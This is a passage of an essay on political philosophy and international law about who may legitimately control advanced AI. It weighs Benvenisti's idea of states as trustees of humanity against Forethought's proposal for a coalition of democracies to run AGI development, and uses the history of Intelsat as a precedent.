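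Whether a dictator's signature is good enough depends on what the treaty does. His signature on a ban on using AI to make biological weapons is enough, because the ban protects his subjects and takes nothing from them that they could reasonably want. If he instead backed American control of AI in return for advanced surveillance tools, his signature would be no evidence of his subjects' consent. Many agreements would fall between these, such as a limit on how much computing power a country may use. Those agreements could let people complain directly to an independent body, as some human rights treaties do, so that they didn't depend entirely on a government they never chose.

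States can also refuse consent, and the state with the most dangerous systems may have the most to gain by refusing. The Security Council can in principle bind every UN member, but the United States and the other four permanent members can each veto its decisions. According to the Stimson Center, the permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. No African or Latin American country has a permanent seat.

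Christiano argues in "Climate Change and State Consent" (2015) that states have a duty to cooperate against global catastrophes, so a state that rejects a treaty on such a matter owes the others a good explanation. Kratsios gave the Council an explanation when he said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." That is a serious reason to be wary of a global regulator in 2026. But it is also a reason to want an international panel of scientists, and the United States had voted against appointing one.

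## The proposal that states owe duties to foreigners as trustees of humanity

Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that each government should legislate for its own people. A government that does so could still owe something to the foreigners its laws affect, and the Israeli international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti has tried to work out what. Benvenisti (2013) writes in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* that being sovereign used to be like owning a large estate, cut off from other estates by rivers or deserts. Today it is more like owning a small flat in a crowded tower block that two hundred families share and none can leave. The owner may still lock her door, but her own family's vote isn't enough to let her knock down a wall that holds up the flat above.

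### Three grounds and a short list of duties

Benvenisti, in an *AJIL Symposium* on the article, gives three grounds for calling states trustees of humanity. First, self-determination is supposed to let a people run its own life, which it can't do if foreign governments decide much of that life without consulting it. Second, all individuals have equal moral worth, so a government that treats foreigners worse than citizens must be able to justify the difference. Third, the earth belongs to everyone, so each state owes the others an explanation for keeping part of it to itself. Benvenisti (2015), in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, traces the third idea to Cicero, who compared the world to a theatre where people have a right to their seats only until the show ends.

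The argument about the earth fits rivers and farmland better than AI, because people built Fable 5. An Indian news agency whose articles were used to train a model might say that the model is partly made from common property, but this supports a claim to payment better than a claim to be heard on export policy. The argument from self-determination fits AI well. Kenyans can elect a government that promises to modernize the tax office with AI, but their vote counts for less if officials in Washington decide which AI Kenya can have.

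From these grounds Benvenisti derives a few minimal duties. A state must:

- take foreigners' interests into account when it makes and carries out policy
- give the people whom its policies affect a voice in the decision
- accommodate their interests when this costs it nothing, and bear some cost in a catastrophe.

Legislatures, governments and courts all have these duties, whether or not other states do the same. The duty to accommodate others when the state loses nothing by it goes back to Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist. He thought people might have accepted private ownership on condition that others could still use a thing when this helped them and did the owner no harm. Similarly, the law of the sea lets ships sail through an international strait even where it lies in one state's waters.

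States keep much of their discretion under this theory. They may put their own citizens first, and Benvenisti proposes only minimal duties because he doesn't want to burden states before anyone has worked out how to share the burden. One of his sources, the eighteenth-century philosopher Christian Wolff, held that a nation with plenty of grain ought to sell some to a nation that is short of it, unless it fears going hungry itself. Wolff let the nation with the grain judge that risk, and the other nation had to accept its decision. Benvenisti improves on this by requiring the nation with the grain to hear the other nation before it decides.

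Benvenisti's trusteeship also gives no state a licence to intervene in another. Governments that claim to act for humanity have often wanted to intervene abroad, whereas he wants states to include foreigners in decisions made at home. He thinks the theory's main promise is to limit powerful countries, writing that "global leadership generates global accountability obligations". The theory therefore can't support a claim like Truman's in 1945, when he named the United States trustee of the atomic bomb.

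### McCrudden's objections

Christopher McCrudden, in the same *AJIL Symposium*, agrees that states have moral duties beyond their borders but doubts that Benvenisti has shown where they come from. Equal moral worth might imply different duties depending on why people have it. It most obviously supports a duty not to violate foreigners' human rights, which is much narrower than a duty to weigh their interests in every decision. Benvenisti also describes states' control of territory as the result of a collective decision by humanity, but McCrudden points out that there is no historical evidence of one. Benvenisti could drop that claim without much loss, because the arguments from self-determination and equal worth don't depend on it.

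The objection about scope is harder to answer. When McCrudden wrote, British politicians were arguing over whether to obey the European Court of Human Rights on prisoners' voting rights, or even leave the European Convention on Human Rights. Governments with far worse records could cite British defiance to excuse their own. It is unclear whether a member of Parliament, or someone writing a think-tank report, would have a duty to consider that risk. The duties would be more manageable if they covered only official decisions with foreseeable and serious effects abroad, as rules on cross-border pollution usually do. A government's decision to withhold a frontier model from other countries would clearly still be covered.

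McCrudden also worries that the duties are the same for every state, so that Haiti would owe Americans what the United States owes Haitians. Haitian laws affect few Americans, but the duties could still burden weaker states because companies count as affected foreigners too. If Kenya drafted an AI law, OpenAI would have a right to be heard, and it would probably present its case before anyone from Uganda did. The duties would serve Benvenisti's purpose better if they grew with a state's power over outsiders.

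### Trusteeship and empire

European empires also claimed to look after humanity. *Sovereign Trusteeship and Empire* (Fitzmaurice, 2015) shows how colonizers used each of the ideas behind Benvenisti's theory. William Strachey, secretary of the English colony in Virginia, argued in 1612 that human fellowship gave the English a right to come and trade, which the native people had no right to forbid. A few years earlier, members of the Virginia Company had debated whether to publish a justification of their colony. They decided to wait until the Powhatans, who lived there, acted against them, which would let them call a war of conquest self-defence. They expected the fleet they were about to send to provoke such an act.

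Colonial powers also used concern for other people's interests to justify colonization. The powers that met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 to settle the rules for colonizing Africa promised to improve the "moral and material well-being" of its people. Travers Twiss, a British jurist at the conference, argued that Europeans could bring order to the Congo without violating anyone's existing rights. He was secretly working for King Leopold II of Belgium, under whose rule several million Congolese died.

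Benvenisti can reply that the duties he proposes limit what a state may do and give it no power over anyone else. But people may later use an argument for limiting state power to justify extending it. On Fitzmaurice's reading, the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria wrote about hospitality partly to criticize the conquest of the Americas, and later colonizers used the same argument to justify conquest. The *Introduction* (2015) to a collection of articles on the theory describes how rulers who failed to use their natural resources for everyone's benefit came to be seen as fair targets for a takeover. Someone could easily make the same argument about AI. If Taiwan holds its chip factories in trust for humanity, a stronger state might justify seizing them by claiming that Taiwan is a poor trustee.

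Fitzmaurice doesn't think this history rules the idea out. He compares political concepts to tools such as gunpowder or antibiotics, which people can put to new uses, and says we have to look at how a speaker uses them. With AI, it helps to ask whose duties a government is describing. A president who calls the United States a trustee and then lists its duties to Kenya is using the word as Benvenisti does, while a list of Kenya's duties to the United States would be closer to Leopold's use.

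Benvenisti accepts most of the history but keeps the word "trustee" because that history warns people to expect abuse. He thinks "stewardship" is a worse term because it carries no such warning. People need trustees when they can't check for themselves what someone is doing with their interests, so in his view "we should not trust our trustees" and should treat them as suspects who have to prove that they have behaved properly.

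### Who would enforce the duties

Suspicion is useful only if somebody can act on it. In *Empire and the Political Economy of Fiduciary Law*, Davis describes how the Dakota writer Zitkala-Ša travelled around eastern Oklahoma in the 1920s to study its probate courts. The courts had put many Native landowners under guardians, and she and her co-authors reported "legalized plunder" of these owners' land and wealth. The guardians had legal duties to the people whose property they managed, and judges were there to enforce those duties. But the judges depended on votes from communities where many people were profiting from the land.

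There is even less enforcement for Benvenisti's duties. McCrudden notes that foreigners couldn't enforce them in their own courts or before an international one, though the duties might carry some weight in the courts of the state that made the decision. Benvenisti left review by outside tribunals for later work. He worried that the judges might be biased, might know less than the government they were correcting, and might stifle democratic debate in the country concerned. These worries are reasonable, and Americans would raise them about a foreign judge ruling on their AI policy. Without outside review, though, the state that owes the duties also judges whether it has met them.

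Trusteeship may be the wrong model for states' duties to foreigners. Straumann (2015), in *Early Modern Sovereignty and Its Limits*, points out that when early modern writers used Roman private law to limit rulers, the beneficiaries were always the ruler's own people. He doubts that the model can extend to all humanity, and suggests relying on what Grotius called *imperfect* duties. An imperfect duty is like charity, which people ought to give although no particular beggar has a right to their money, whereas a perfect duty is like a debt, which the lender can demand. Imperfect duties may describe what states now do for foreigners more accurately than trusteeship does. But if hearing foreigners is only an imperfect duty, the US government does not wrong a person in Nairobi by failing to hear her.

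### The 2025 climate opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice used Benvenisti's phrase for a somewhat different purpose. The UN General Assembly had asked the court what international law requires of states on climate change. In its unanimous opinion, the court said that fairness between generations expresses the idea that present generations are "trustees of humanity" who must preserve decent living conditions and pass them on.

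That passage describes generations as trustees for people not yet born, rather than states as trustees for foreigners. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, still finds the opinion strikingly close to his theory. He argues that it supports the theory by rejecting a purely domestic view of what governments are responsible for, treating sovereignty as part of a wider order, and requiring states to consider others. It also develops the theory in ways he hadn't foreseen. He thinks the theory can, in turn, resolve when states' duties over greenhouse gases arise, which the court left open.

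The court's main conclusions support Benvenisti more than the phrase does. The court held that every state must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, even if it has joined no climate treaty. Benvenisti had argued for this kind of duty to outsiders, which a state can't escape by withholding consent. But this is a duty not to cause harm, so it would be more useful to a country whose hospitals an American model had hacked than to one that merely had to do without the model.

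The opinion is also advisory. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in 1985, after Nicaragua sued it, so another country would usually need American consent to challenge American AI policy there.

### How a government could hear outsiders before withholding a model

Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model that is unusually good at designing proteins. It could speed up work on vaccines, and it might help someone make a virus more dangerous. The US government wants to keep it from everyone abroad for a year. Benvenisti's duties are general, but states already follow more detailed rules in other fields, and with some of those added the decision might go like this:

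1. The government notifies other governments of what it plans, for how long, and what kind of danger it fears, without explaining how to cause the danger.
2. Anyone abroad with a serious stake can submit evidence. That includes a vaccine institute in Dakar that wants the model, and also people who would be in danger if it got into the wrong hands. A public advocate speaks for those who can't afford a law firm in Washington.
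3. Officials look for ways to help that add no danger. For example, the institute might send its questions to a supervised American team, which runs them and returns the safe results.
4. The government publishes its reasons, including why weaker safeguards wouldn't do and what would change its mind.
5. Somebody outside the deciding department reviews the refusal and can overturn it. The restriction ends after a year unless the government goes through the steps again.

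The notice requirement can still apply in an emergency. Under the UN convention on shared rivers, which Benvenisti cites, a state planning a project that could seriously harm its neighbours must tell them and normally give them six months to reply. If public safety makes the project urgent, the state may start at once, but it must formally declare the urgency, hand over its data and consult any neighbour that asks. A similar rule would have allowed the order of June 2026 to take effect that Friday evening but required an explanation soon afterwards.

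Requiring hearings and reasons also has a precedent. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled on an American ban on shrimp from countries that didn't do enough to protect sea turtles. It accepted the ban's aim but objected that American officials had turned countries down without a formal hearing or written reasons. The United States changed its procedure, and Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost in 2001. The new procedure made the ban fairer without ending it, which is about as much as such a procedure can be expected to achieve.

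A duty to accommodate foreigners only when the state loses nothing by it could easily require nothing. A government that wants to stay ahead of everyone else will see any useful model in foreign hands as a loss, so it will never find a request it has to grant. The duty has force only if officials may refuse a request because it adds danger, but not because it would reduce their country's advantage. Since Benvenisti lets states give priority to their citizens' interests, an American official could argue that keeping the advantage is also a valid reason to refuse. A pandemic would weaken that argument, because Benvenisti expects states to bear some burden in a catastrophe, and the institute in Dakar would then have a strong claim to the model's help.

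### An American court for foreigners' complaints

Review is the hardest step to imagine, since it lets a foreigner challenge a national security decision, but the United States has set up a body that hears such challenges to its surveillance. It did so under pressure, after the EU's highest court in July 2020 struck down the arrangement that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no effective remedy against American spying. A great deal of trade depended on those transfers. In October 2022 President Biden signed an executive order that limited electronic surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate, and directed the attorney general to create the review body, called the Data Protection Review Court.

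Suppose a woman in Lyon suspects that American agencies have unlawfully collected her emails. She can complain to the French data protection authority without proving that anyone collected them. The authority forwards the complaint to a civil liberties officer in the office of the Director of National Intelligence. The officer investigates and can order a remedy. She can then ask the court to review the outcome. Three judges from outside the government examine the secret file. So does a *special advocate*, who argues for her interests but isn't her lawyer and can't tell her what the file contains. If the judges find a violation, they can order the agencies to delete the data, and the agencies must obey.

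At the end she receives a standard reply saying that the judges either found no violation or ordered a remedy. It doesn't tell her which, or whether anyone spied on her.

The court's independence has limits too. It belongs to the executive branch, and the attorney general appoints its judges for four-year terms but can remove them only for causes such as misconduct. The judges apply American rules and can't consider whether those rules are fair to the French. They hear complaints only from places that the attorney general has designated: the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Britain and Switzerland. To qualify, a country has to protect Americans' data suitably in return, and designating it must serve American national interests. Kenya isn't designated, so people there can't complain to the court. On Benvenisti's theory that is a serious defect, because what the United States owes a Kenyan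 doesn't depend on what Kenya can offer Americans.

The American court's position in 2026 was insecure. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, had asked the EU's General Court to annul the new data arrangement. The General Court refused in September 2025, finding the American court independent enough, and Latombe appealed the next month. However, the General Court had assessed the arrangement as it stood in July 2023, when the European Commission approved it. In January 2025 President Trump had removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which is supposed to review the complaints system every year. The removals left the board without a quorum, and it was still unable to act when 2026 began. A president could also abolish the American court without asking Congress, by revoking the order that created it.

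Parts of this system would work well for AI. The special advocate would be the most useful, because officials could show one person exactly what the protein model can do without showing the applicant, who might be seeking that information. The standard reply would not help the institute in Dakar, which already knows that it was refused and needs to know whether it has won. A reviewing court for AI would also need a rule that makes foreigners' interests count. Otherwise it would check only whether officials had followed American law, which might allow them to ignore the institute's interests.

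### Being heard and giving authority

If Congress passed all of this into law and opened the procedure to people in every country, American voters would have chosen a government that hears foreigners, gives them reasons and sometimes loses to them before an independent judge. The foreigners would still not have authorized that government. Similarly, an employer may have to consult its workers before closing a factory, but the decision remains the employer's.

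Benvenisti's theory can't authorize one state to control advanced AI for all humanity, because it makes *every* state a trustee of humanity. Even if humanity once divided the earth among states, Senegal received its part on the same terms as the United States. If Senegal built a powerful model, it would owe foreigners a hearing, but it wouldn't have to leave the development of such models to Americans.

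The duties would, however, do more than soften the effects of American power. The institute in Dakar could contest a refusal, which is half of what Pettit thinks it takes to escape domination. It would have no share in choosing who decides, but this would still be much better than depending on an official's goodwill. A government that accepted such review would also have a stronger case that it is permitted to withhold the protein model, since it could show that it had considered the people who would go without.

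Giving a foreign institute a hearing would not strengthen a government's case for stopping it from training a model itself. A man who asks a farmer's opinion before forbidding him to build on the farmer's own land still needs a right to forbid it, and asking doesn't give him one. If the institute's model would endanger others, that danger might justify stopping the institute, with or without a hearing.

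A mandate limited by these duties therefore makes unauthorized power less harmful and less arbitrary, which matters a great deal to the people under it, but it doesn't authorize stewardship. The limits also depend on American politics, because the voters who adopted them could elect a Congress that repealed them. Other states could make the limits more secure by writing them into a treaty with a tribunal that the United States didn't control. If those states also used the treaty to give the United States a role in managing AI for everyone, it would have some outside authorization, but that authorization would come from the treaty rather than from an American election.

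## The proposal for a coalition of democracies with interim control

Negotiating a treaty with every country could take decades, but a few democracies might agree on one much sooner. They could build and control advanced AI together until the world had a better arrangement. Forethought, the research group that published *AI-Enabled Coups*, has written the most detailed plan of this kind, which it concedes is unfair to most people.

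### How an AI project could become a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) begins with the question of whom AGI would obey. Whoever builds it has to decide this, and the obvious answer is the project's own governing board. The board would settle cases that the AI's written rules left unclear and could change the rules. It would therefore control the AI and, by default, whatever the AI helped build next.

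The second step is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that the project soon has superintelligence. The project might then automate nearly the whole economy, quickly raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone from catching up. For a while, the project would decide what happened to the world. It could give power back, for instance by publishing the model's weights, but nobody could force it to.

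Forethought claims only that this outcome is a serious enough possibility to plan for. Whether it happens depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how much the project can do without outside suppliers. Like the lesser-evil argument, this argument also assumes that the AI obeys its builders.

A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government could take it over first. One government acting alone might have to share its AI if other countries threatened war or cut off its supply of chipmaking machines. A coalition would be less vulnerable to such pressure, since it could contain the whole chip supply chain and leave fewer strong rivals outside. The coalition that Forethought recommends could therefore become a world government more easily than the United States could alone, and people outside it would have less power to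 resist.

### Nine founders

Forethought wants governments to lead the project because company boards were not designed to hold political power. It wants several governments involved so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) names nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could join later, including China and Taiwan. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

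The founders would hire one or more companies to do the work and would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide those alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI or when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

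To stop the United States from taking over, half of the data centres would be in other member countries. All the founding governments could switch the data centres off, and each would hold part of the encrypted model weights.

The voting rule has a gap because companies may buy some of the remaining equity but get no votes with it. If they bought all 23 percent that is for sale, and the project counted only equity that carried votes, the American share would be 52/77, or about 67.5 percent, which is just over two thirds. The only remaining limit on the United States in major decisions would then be the requirement that the founders separately agree, which the draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out.

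Forethought would fix each country's voting power in advance because AI might make populations grow very fast. If votes followed population, a country could gain control by creating millions of digital citizens. If every country had one vote, each person in a very small country would have far more influence than each American. But fixed shares go out of date, as the permanent seats on the Security Council have, and Forethought admits it hasn't resolved this.

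The paper describes all these views as "weakly held" and says that many of the details are probably wrong and that there are no plans to take the research further. It also warns that a joint project might be slow and badly run, or might concentrate more power than well-regulated companies would.

### Why Forethought wouldn't start with every country

Forethought's first reason is practical. A global project would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, and pressing for one might lead it to go alone. Like the lesser-evil argument, this gives outsiders a reason to prefer a coalition but no duty to obey it.

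The second reason is that including everyone may add little. Neither a coalition of democracies nor a global arrangement would represent future people, animals or digital minds, which Forethought thinks will make up most of the beings that matter morally. Forethought also argues that the relative increase in people represented would be small. Going from one dictator to 100 million represented people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten.

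This way of counting may be reasonable for measuring how many moral outlooks a government hears, since the second hundred million people probably add fewer new ideas than the first. But it also makes Forethought's own coalition look almost pointless, because the nine founders have a little over twice the population of the United States, and adding the other eight matters less than adding the rest of the world. The better argument for the coalition is that its members can check each other, however many people they represent.

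Finally, Forethought worries that a global democracy might turn authoritarian. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31 percent. That difference is worth taking seriously, but people were answering about their own countries, and someone who wants a strong leader for Indonesia may not want one for the world.

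### Intelsat's temporary majority

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) takes as its model an organization that governments set up in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. It describes how the United States, which was far ahead in this technology, chose to share it. The American government wanted a quick success in the space race and the support of developing countries, and imposing a system on those countries would have been poor propaganda.

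The founding treaty, the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the United States 61 percent of the votes and Britain, the next largest holder, 8.4 percent. (Forethought gives the American share as 60.1 percent, apparently by mistake.) Newcomers could take at most 17 percent in total, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore never fall below 0.83 × 61, or about 50.6 percent.

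The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. It needed partners with another 12.5 percent of the vote for fourteen kinds of important decision, which meant at least one European country had to agree. If the members still disagreed after 60 days about certain budgets, contracts or launches, the United States needed partners with only 8.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so with their support the United States could then override European opposition on those matters.

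In return for these terms, the other countries got a promise to renegotiate. The treaty set a target of 1 January 1970 for a permanent arrangement that would be open to nearly every state and let all its members help to make policy. Talks began in 1969 and took more than two years. The new treaty, in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), came into force on 12 February 1973 and changed the balance considerably:

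| | Interim arrangement | Permanent arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 61 percent at first, never below about 50.6 | 40 percent at most |
| Important decisions | The United States plus at least 8.5 or 12.5 percent | Two thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all the governors but three |
| Manager | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat's own staff, after six years |
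| Assembly with one vote per country | None | Yes, mainly for general policy |

The rule about "all the governors but three" counted governors regardless of their voting shares, so the United States could no longer block a decision that nearly everyone else wanted. Its investment share also kept falling as other countries used the system more. By 1996 it was 19 percent, still the largest of any member, according to GAO. Intelsat transferred its business to a private company in July 2001, according to GAO's *Tax Treatment of Satellite Entities*.

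### Why the United States gave up its majority

Forethought can fairly cite Intelsat as a case in which a dominant democracy accepted temporary control and then gave it up. The promised date helped because it obliged the United States to call a conference, but it didn't force anyone to agree on a replacement for the interim treaty. That treaty stayed in force until a replacement was ready, and the United States could have blocked any replacement because approval required countries holding two thirds of the voting shares.

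The new treaty also had to take effect within eighteen months of opening for signature, and it did so with eight days to spare. If a few governments had been slower, the arrangement with an American majority would have continued.

The United States was willing to settle largely because it already had what it most wanted. It had cared most about early choices, such as the type of satellite, and Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. All sides had expected the American lead in technology to shrink, strengthening the Europeans in later talks. The United States also needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory and agree on radio frequencies.

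Most of this could be reversed with AGI. Forethought itself warns that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing. In the scenario that motivates the proposal, the project becomes more powerful every month, so the founders may need nothing from anyone else by the time they have to renegotiate.

### What a sunset clause has to do

The draft treaty for AGI requires the founders to make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner, but it has no rule for what happens if they fail. This is weaker than a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it. An expert committee may have to decide when AGI has arrived, so whoever appoints the experts could influence when the five years begin.

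The Panama Canal shows how much the default matters. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter signed a treaty to hand the canal to Panama at the end of 1999. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against giving it up, but he left the treaty in place as president, and the handover happened on schedule. It required no new agreement in 1999, and keeping the canal would have meant breaking the treaty.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons for the time being and obliged them to negotiate on disarmament. It also required its members to decide after 25 years how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so the countries without nuclear weapons gave up their chance to refuse renewal. All five nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons.

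A sunset clause for AGI would therefore need a default that the founders would dislike. Ending the project could leave dangerous models unguarded. A safer default would keep existing services running but forbid the project to train stronger models until a much wider group of countries had approved the project's successor. Some of those countries would also need to hold parts of the encrypted weights, because otherwise the founders could ignore the ban.

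Forethought would wait to negotiate until AGI exists, because people could then use it to help design better institutions. That is an advantage, but outsiders would then have the least bargaining power. An agreement negotiated earlier, while the founders still depended on foreign chips, staff and customers, would be less informed but probably fairer.

### How many people a coalition would represent

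With rounded population figures for 2024 and a world total of 8.2 billion, these groups would represent the following shares of humanity:

| Group | Population | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 345 million | 4.2% |
| Forethought's nine founders | 765 million | 9.3% |
| G7 (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) | 790 million | 9.6% |
| G7 with India, Brazil and South Korea | 2.5 billion | 30.5% |

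The figures include children and other residents who can't vote. India, which V-Dem doesn't classify as a democracy, makes the largest difference. Without it, the last group would make up about 13 percent of humanity.

The population shares also overstate how widely such a group would spread power. In Forethought's plan, the United States could decide ordinary questions alone, so a coalition with 9.3 percent of humanity would often act on the authority of a country with 4.2 percent. Americans would have about four times as many votes per person as people in the other eight founding countries.

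Still, if authority means authority over the people who take part, a coalition gains more of it with each new member. If Brazil joins, its 212 million people get a government with some say in the project, and they can vote that government out. Their complaint about being left out then weakens or disappears.

If Brazil joins the coalition, a Kenyan can still complain that others are deciding for her and that neither she nor her government has any part in it. Residents of Puerto Rico, about one percent of the US population, are American citizens but can't vote for president. Few people would tell them that their complaint about this is trivial on the grounds that nearly all other Americans can vote.

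A bigger coalition may still treat the Kenyan better. Brazil and India know what it is like to depend on foreign technology, and they might oppose a rule that hurt poorer countries. She would then have less reason to fear the coalition's decisions, though no more reason to think it had a right to make them. But growth would also leave her with fewer potential allies. When 70 percent of humanity is outside the coalition, the outsiders can work together to build an alternative, which they could not do if they were only 5 percent.

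### Benefits on the coalition's terms

Forethought takes outsiders' interests seriously, partly because frightened countries might steal the model or attack the project. To be "in good standing", a country outside the coalition would have to stop training frontier models. In return, it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, a share of the profits, and a promise that coalition members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty. The project would exclude countries that didn't qualify from AI-related trade.

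The plan reserves 10 percent of the equity for countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, Kenya would receive about 0.06 percent of the total equity. On hypothetical profits of $1 trillion a year, its share would be about $600 million, or roughly $11 for each Kenyan. Kenya would pay nothing for its shares, while the founders would have invested to get theirs. But this would be a small return for giving up the right to build a technology that might run most of the world's economy.

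The project would also decide which countries were in good standing. Under Pettit's account of domination, nine governments that can withdraw a country's access at will dominate it just as a single government would. Disagreements among the nine may offer some protection. But outsiders would have no kill switch to protect them from the founders, as the founders have against the United States. Forethought itself calls its founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

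Governments in a coalition would still answer to their own voters. In March 2021, when Covid vaccines were scarce, Italy used a new European Union rule to block a shipment of about 250,000 doses to Australia, a friendly democracy. The EU exported tens of millions of doses that spring, but its governments faced angry voters who were still waiting for their own. A coalition would face the same pressure if it had to choose between running AI for its own hospitals and running it for Kenya's.

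The coalition could still be a provisional holder in Kant's sense if it opened its membership, let outsiders enforce the end date, and limited its restrictions to what safety required. It would then have good grounds for guarding its own models, but not for forbidding a Kenyan laboratory from training a harmless one.

### What middle powers could do

A coalition that the United States organizes is likely to suit the United States. Forethought therefore suggests that the other democracies form a bloc before bargaining with the United States. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc in the Intelsat talks. They considered threatening to build a rival system, but their technology wasn't good enough, so they accepted an American majority in return for a promise to renegotiate.

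Today's middle powers have more to bargain with. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need. Forethought lists other forms of pressure, including closing markets to American AI, forbidding citizens to work on American projects, and starting a joint venture like Airbus. It also lists selling chipmaking equipment to China, which would be at odds with building an alliance of democracies. Many of these threats sound unlikely now, as Forethought admits, but governments might act differently if they thought AGI was close.

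In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers had to act together. He said Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies on AI so that it wouldn't have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies.

Alex Amadori and colleagues proposed a more ambitious coalition in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would try to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence, and would use trade restrictions to bring other countries in. Elections would give it no more authority than they would give Forethought's coalition. Its case would rest on the danger superintelligence poses to everyone, and it would have the advantage of asking its members to accept the same ban as everyone else.

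Middle powers could also gain a great deal for themselves without improving the position of other countries. If South Korea and the Netherlands won seats on the board, they might defend a rule that kept Kenya out, since each new member would dilute their votes. Intelsat's founders limited newcomers to 17 percent for similar reasons.

### Whether including everyone would give autocracies a veto

Supporters of the coalition can answer that all these critics are comparing it with a global agreement that doesn't exist. The Baruch Plan needed Soviet agreement and never got it. When the United States planned Intelsat, it kept the first negotiations out of the UN, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would drag them out. The small group that did negotiate took two years to sign a treaty. If AGI is only a few years away, a negotiation among 193 governments might finish after the question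 of who controls it had been settled. Autocracies might also use a veto to weaken limits on surveillance, which would hurt their own citizens most.

This is a strong argument for starting small, particularly against someone who would let the United States act alone until every country agreed. But a founding group could act quickly and still commit itself to admitting others on published terms. Countries could also have a say without a veto, as most of Intelsat's members did. They could vote in an assembly, sit on the body that judges who is in good standing, or take complaints to a tribunal.

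Excluding autocracies also has risks. Forethought notes that its coalition is less likely than a UN project to include China, and that this could lead to a race or a war. A war would endanger Chinese citizens, whom neither their own government nor the coalition had consulted. Offering China membership on terms the founders had already written might not reduce that danger much.

Intelsat grew without giving every new member a veto. In spring 1970 it had 74 member countries (COMSAT, 1970), and the United States still had its guaranteed majority. The newest member was Yugoslavia, a communist one-party state, which joined in time to take part in the talks on the permanent treaty.
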